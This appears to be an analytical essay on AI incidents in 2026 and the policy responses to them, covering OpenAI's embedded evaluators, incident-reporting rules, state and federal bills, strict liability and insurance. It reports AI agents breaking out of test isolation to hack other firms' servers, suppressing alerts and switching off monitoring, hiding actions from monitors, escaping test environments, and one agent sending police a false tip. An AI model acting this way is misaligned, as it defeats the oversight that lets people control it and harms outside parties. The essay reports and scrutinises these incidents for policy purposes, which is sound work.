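Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, but his argument deserves an answer, because a developer that believes its own work endangers the public has reason to stop even if nobody else does. Anthropic argues against pausing alone because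 less careful rivals would carry on. That argument is more convincing for risks from a competitor's future model than for break-ins during a company's own tests, which the company can prevent by stopping the tests.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI tried a version of this before Altman's promise, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

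In September Altman had promised to match Anthropic, which had offered evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the November agreements and the choice of organisations but argues that they fall short of that promise. The terms for Apollo, which will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, bear this out. They are also much more generous than those of the summer pilot:

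| | METR and Redwood, July–August | Apollo, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people |
| Length | About three weeks | Four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI authorises |
| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to reveal what OpenAI removed | Two reports, with the right to explain how removals affect the conclusions |

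Apollo will have roughly 100 person-weeks on site, compared with about 6 in the pilot. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), its researchers have to stay within the agreed questions and send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI. An employee is freer to follow a suspicion from one project to another and ask a colleague about it. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or trade secrets, or because it is technically difficult to provide, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

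Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was left out, but not what it was.

The four organisations will look at different parts of OpenAI's work. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed, with some freedom to choose what to investigate. In a second assessment, it will check whether OpenAI's monitoring can recognise such behaviour. Transluce will check whether the tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on releases.

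ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This gives outsiders access to the stage where the September incident happened, which a review just before release would miss. Reuters had reported in October that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, which makes some limits on access reasonable. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still expand access to the level Altman promised.

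### What happened after the August measures

The September incident is the clearest test of the August measures so far. OpenAI had strengthened its isolation after July, but a model still got out within about two months. The consequences seem to have been much smaller than in July, when agents gained control of servers at another company. In September, one model had brief and limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded by stopping all training of its most capable models, whereas in early July it had repaired a service and carried on.

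A comparison of two incidents can't show how much of the improvement came from the new safeguards. The September model may have been attempting an easier task or may have had less time. Even if there were no escapes in October and November, that would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. If such escapes happened once every two months on average, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of none in that period.

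Monitoring, the safeguard that OpenAI expanded most after July, also had problems. According to the lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents its own staff were using had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later the company published research which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and publishing these problems, but monitoring offers little protection against the agents that most need it if they can turn it off.

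METR and Redwood found several other weaknesses during their summer visit. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. The evaluators examined the system only as it was up to 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the expanded version works. Still, two outside organizations found serious flaws in three weeks, which suggests that such visits are worthwhile.

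Disclosures alone don't reliably show whether incidents became rarer. Companies often reported break-ins weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it is unsure how significant they are. It has also been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

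Many of these disclosures concern old incidents, so a fair comparison would list each incident by the date it happened and divide the number of incidents by how much work the agents did. Anthropic has published one such rate, reporting that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. Repeating the test on later models would show whether the tendency is falling, but not how often attempts succeed against real defences.

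Outsiders have checked OpenAI's account of the July breach more thoroughly than its account of the repairs. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what happened on its network. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw in its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found in the pilot, but they have not verified this. OpenAI is also the only public source for its claims that its agents found no easy, hidden route to the internet in September and that its pauses came at "great cost". It has given no figure for that cost in money or lost computing.

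### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's November account

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches. In the autumn he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company strengthens its safeguards only when problems appear. That approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

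OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Its record since July partly supports both sides. OpenAI extended monitoring to its hacking tests after one of them led to a breach, and it searched its remaining internet connections for flaws after a model had used one. But it slowed work on Astra before that model had harmed anyone, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Both decisions came in the months after the breach, so they don't show that OpenAI would have made them without it.

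Robinson's point about layers fits the July breach well. OpenAI had monitors and filters, but in that test it relied almost entirely on isolation. Suppose isolation and monitoring each fail to stop one attempt in ten. If their failures are unrelated, using both lets through only one attempt in a hundred. But an AI agent that looks for weaknesses may defeat both in the same way, and then the second layer adds much less. Nuclear engineers must also plan for shared failures, such as a flood that disables all the generators at once, but their equipment doesn't search for gaps in the safety system.

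On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's own layers of safeguards, from training through internal use to public release. The company concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it could not rely on isolation alone. Training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

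Staff can also use a system called Control Room to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that OpenAI built this control into the computers that run its models, so research teams do not each have to add their own. This addresses a weakness, since Robinson's essay cites a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. But if staff take the full hour that the monitoring rules allow before giving the order, the speed of the switch hardly matters, so the automatic stop is the more important change.

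Protection is weaker once OpenAI's own staff start using a model. They can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's training and on monitoring. The agents that suppressed alerts were also in internal use. The July gap was in testing, and OpenAI has done a great deal to close it. The next serious failure may be more likely to come from internal use, where a model kept offline would be much less useful.

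### Proposals at the end of November

On 22 November Pachocki argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. Two days later, Exame summarised an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that the companies' unreleased models were more capable but harder to control in internal tests, and that the companies might never release some of them. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to do this for its whole next generation of models.

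Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model that led it was never meant for release. Anthropic similarly told Axios that internal use carries its own risks.

On 30 November, four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published an essay credited partly to Altman that proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models.

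The proposed thresholds would rely partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before anyone gives the model tools, so a threshold could take effect before an incident. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests, and has promised to publish its own progress on perplexity.

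This is a conditional commitment on a larger scale than the earlier safety frameworks, and it would meet Robinson's demand for safeguards before failures. But OpenAI wants the standards to apply to other developers too, so that careful ones don't fall behind. It says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules.

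## AI law before and after incidents

OpenAI wants limits on advanced AI that also bind its rivals, and only governments can impose those. By the time OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several governments had passed laws against AI disasters that had not happened. In other cases, legislators passed a rule against a particular harm only after AI had caused it.

### Laws written before the harm

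| Law | Decision | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | Safety duties for risky uses of AI and for general-purpose models | Duties for risky uses postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plans, yearly audits, ability to shut a model down | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
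| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Safety disclosures, incident reports, a state oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed days before the Hugging Face breach | Safeguards with yearly independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its strictest duties were for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, in the same month as the breach, a law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards for companies to follow weren't ready, so the postponement was not a reaction to the breach. The duties for general-purpose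 models, which matter more for an incident like the breach, had already applied for almost a year.

Colorado also retreated from an early law. It passed a broad AI act in 2024, but in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main duties in Colorado's original act never took effect, and the EU's high-risk duties haven't yet, so nobody knows what either would achieve.

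California's SB 1047 would have required more of developers than the state laws that followed it. Before they began training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have had to report, within 72 hours, incidents that merely increased the risk of mass harm, including a model acting on its own. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings.

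A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires neither a shutdown capability nor audits. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The breach might still have fallen under a clause that applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this clause the only trigger in the law that doesn't require confirmed harm.

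SB 53 had been in force for six months when the breach happened. It mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans, so it could not make OpenAI monitor a test that its plans had overlooked. That is a reason to doubt this particular early law, but it is little evidence of what SB 1047's stronger duties would have done.

The early laws that survived were ones developers could accept. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, a reporter told Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of developers' safeguards, so its law may prove the strongest of the three, but the first audit is more than a year away.

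### From teenagers' deaths to a chatbot law

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company in October, and it announced new protections for young users that week. Two families in Texas sued in December. Days later, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18.

A California state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, in January 2025. That April a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Also in August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 other attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). OpenAI introduced parental controls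 in September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, almost 20 months after the death of Sewell Setzer, another teenage chatbot user.

The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. The companies must also remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

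Two weeks later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. SB 243 doesn't require this, so the lawsuits probably influenced the decision more than the new law did. In these cases companies mostly acted when families sued, so the delay between a death and a lawsuit mattered. Setzer's mother sued eight months after he died.

States still sued OpenAI after SB 243 took effect. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, in what the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes as the first such suit by a state. A bipartisan group of eight states followed in October, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Some of these claims concern events before SB 243 took effect, so those claims are not evidence that the law failed. There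 is also no good evidence yet that the law has reduced the number of young people harmed.

### From sexualised images to a European ban

The EU's AI Act originally dealt with deepfakes by requiring people to label them. A label does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image. In late December 2025, Grok users began producing thousands of these images, and in January the European Commission opened an investigation into X, the platform that hosts Grok.

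The Digital Omnibus was already before the European Parliament and the member states. Legislators added to it a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban became law seven months after the surge in images. It has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge its results.

The response came after the harm and was stronger than the early rule it supplemented. It was also fast by EU standards, because a suitable bill was already in progress. That bill mainly aimed to lighten and delay the AI Act, so the law that banned a harm that had just been widely seen also weakened duties written before any harm occurred.

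The United States took longer to pass a narrower law. In 2023, a student at a Texas school made fake nude images of several girls in his or her class, and some of the girls campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The EU's ban applies to the systems that create the images.

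### Bills drafted before the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. They cited the breach but had not written the bill in response to it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. The train control law that passed after the Chatsworth crash had also been proposed before the crash.

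Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems. They would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days, and the department could then order a shutdown. A company that ignored an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

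Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (2026) concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. One of the models was also unreleased, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

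The argument for excluding structured testing is that tests are supposed to bring out dangerous behaviour, and developers would test less if every simulated attack became a reportable incident. But the servers at Hugging Face were not part of the test, so a regulator could argue that the agents left structured testing when they left their isolated environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says the federal cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules, and those rules might settle the question. Congress could settle it more reliably by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

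Even a clear shutdown power would have been of little use to the government in July, because neither it nor OpenAI knew during the attack that OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended.

The sponsors' other example was a case in which the government acted before any known harm. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. The government had used an existing law to impose a large restriction early, but the export rule was a clumsy tool because American customers also lost access, which the government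 had not intended.

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, is broader. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote it, had published a 269-page draft of a wider AI package on 4 June, so most of its ideas also predate the breach. The bill would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could therefore apply to an unreleased model under test, whereas the Kill Switch Act as written probably could not.

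Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require testing, published safety plans and regular outside reviews. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No disclosed incident has caused that much harm, but a judge could halt a model before it harmed anyone, because the bill requires only a foreseeable danger. No other federal agency could suspend a model, so none could achieve the effect of the June export controls by other means.

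### Whether federal law should override the states

*Preemption* means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

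The Trump administration and the technology industry had been seeking something similar for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's assumptions.

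With a single standard, companies could spend less on comparing definitions and more on safety. Small firms would benefit most, since they can least afford to follow 50 sets of rules. The danger is fixing the standard before anyone knows what the next incident will be. Some versions of the proposal would block state rules for three years. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Grok's images and the breach at Hugging Face both happened within eight months.

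On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would make the federal rules a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. States could still respond to new harms, and companies would still face different rules in different places. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month she had not published the text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

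### The accord, the investigations and the lawsuits

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but no one can enforce the agreement in court. In October the White House ordered developers to disclose any known incidents immediately and to help the organisations affected, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, called the order the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of developers.

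The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. State officials responded to the breach more directly. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month.

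California sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks on 16 November, the first state to do so. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In a statement, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up the profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July.

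The claims that Bonta's office has emphasised rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Unlike specific laws, these general laws don't require anyone to foresee how a harm will happen. But they are vague, so a developer can't know beforehand exactly which precautions would satisfy a court.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins on that point, companies will find it harder to ignore their voluntary commitments, because one that publishes a safeguard and doesn't apply it could be sued. Developers might respond by keeping their promises. They might also make fewer promises, or replace "will" with "may", unless a law such as SB 53 requires them to publish something definite.

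### After the midterm elections

| Response | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | No known result |
| White House accord | 29 September | Signed, voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Reported by 5 November | Private draft |
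| California's suit against OpenAI | 16 November | Before a state court |

Almost five months after the breach, Congress had passed no law in response to it. The House left in September for a recess of about six weeks, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators still hadn't agreed on the main ideas of a bill, or on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

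Public attention has lasted longer than it does after many disasters. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Part of that concern is about how data centres affect electricity bills and neighbourhoods, which legislators could address without doing anything about rogue agents.

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republicans to pass them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lieu, whom House Democrats have chosen for their fourth-highest post, hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

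The breach has changed which proposals get attention more than it has changed the law. For example, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the recent incidents to press for a vote on their existing bill for a federal AI testing programme (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). So far, the measures that constrain a particular company, such as subpoenas and lawsuits, rely on powers governments already had.

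### A stress test of reporting rules

Most of these laws and bills require developers to report serious incidents, which helps only if the right incidents qualify. Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test whether they do. They first collected 27 candidate criteria from AI laws and from reporting systems in fields such as finance and public health, then narrowed them to eight. The criteria form a series of gates, starting with whether AI helped cause the incident. Later gates include whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible and whether the incident was a near miss.

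Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The researchers worked through what investigators would have known at different times, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see whether the classification changed.

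| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Severe when combined |
| An AI agent platform exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when combined |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of a wider risk |
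| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a future school shooter's violent chats | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern across borders |
| Russian-linked websites fed propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | Pattern across borders |

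The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but had the most trouble with harms that were small and numerous. A single fake image might score 2 or 3 on a 5-point severity scale, and only all the images taken together were serious enough to escalate. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together, but the EU's financial regulations require firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

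The study found three other common faults in existing rules. Some require actual harm, but a developer that sees its model help someone with a weapon may never learn what that person did next. Some use criteria that engineers can't easily measure, such as the EU law's reference to violations of fundamental rights. Others set thresholds too high. SB 53 sets limits as high as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it misses moderate disasters.

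The last fault is that the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These cases occur all the time, so companies would have to report constantly if the rules counted them as an incident, and never if the rules did not. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerated level and reporting increases above it, as banks do with fraud. If the tolerated level were 0.08 per cent, a rise from 0.07 to 0.10 would trigger a report. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, and a tolerated level set at today's rate might make a serious harm look acceptable.

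This was a small test, and the people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and did the scoring. Some results depend heavily on judgement. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4, the threshold for severe harm, in any category of the scale, and they qualified only because the assessors combined many cases. The study assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The breach would probably have met the study's criteria for immediate escalation, which treat a developer's loss of control as urgent even if nobody is hurt.

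Such criteria leave out the February 2026 school shooting in British Columbia because a chatbot did not cause the attack, even though OpenAI may have had information that could have helped prevent it. Plaintiffs in more than 30 lawsuits over the shooting are now asking courts to consider ChatGPT's part in it.

### Strict liability

A law can also influence developers before an incident by making them pay for the harm afterwards. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody has established what that means for a new technology. Under *strict liability*, they need to show only that the company caused the harm. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes, however secure the cage.

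In the earlier example, a developer skipped a month of testing that would have cost $10 million, because it expected to bear only a fifth of the $30 million in harm that testing would prevent. If the developer had to bear all of the harm, it would test. The government wouldn't need to know which tests were best, since the developer would have a strong incentive to find out. Florida's suit over ChatGPT already includes a claim of strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

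But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has no financial reason to buy a $500 million safeguard that would remove the risk. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what they are owed. Liability is weakest for the disasters that worry people most, including any that would leave no working courts.

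The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for dangerous near misses before a catastrophe left them unable to pay. But courts would have to estimate how close a catastrophe had been, and the experiments on near misses suggest that people judge this badly.

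Kahn also mentions two side effects of strict liability. It could discourage companies from publishing model weights, because they would remain responsible for copies they couldn't control or recall. People who consider publication too risky might welcome that, but it would also hurt researchers who rely on open models. Strict liability could also push AI companies into their customers' business, because a developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes with its model may prefer to offer the finished service itself. As Tsoy's model showed, moving liability from one company to another may leave safety unchanged.

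### Compulsory insurance

If developers had to insure against catastrophic harm, they would pay for the risk every year, even before an incident occurred. Insuring against a 1 per cent annual chance of $10 billion in damage would cost at least $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year.

The usual objection to insurance is *moral hazard*: people take less care when someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge careless customers more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. Some insurers have paid for safety research. Others have charged too little to win customers, or have encouraged companies to meet requirements only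 on paper and hide information.

Trout expects insurance to help least with small product faults, because customers already punish those. He expects it to help more with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, where companies may be overconfident, short of money or counting on a government rescue. He therefore opposes requiring insurance for everyday risks and prefers to require it only for catastrophes. Under his proposal, a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few large companies. Each developer would lose money if a rival had a disaster, giving it a reason to insist on high standards, much as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only itself.

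Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal also depends on pricing the risk, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. If experts' estimates of the annual chance of a $10 billion loss range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, a fair annual premium could be anywhere from $10 million to $500 million. Governments might also treat insurance as a substitute for safety rules, an objection Trout considers.

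An insurer would need to know about near misses to narrow that range. But a developer whose premium rises after every report has a reason not to report them, so compulsory insurance would work better alongside a law that requires developers to report near misses to someone besides the insurer.
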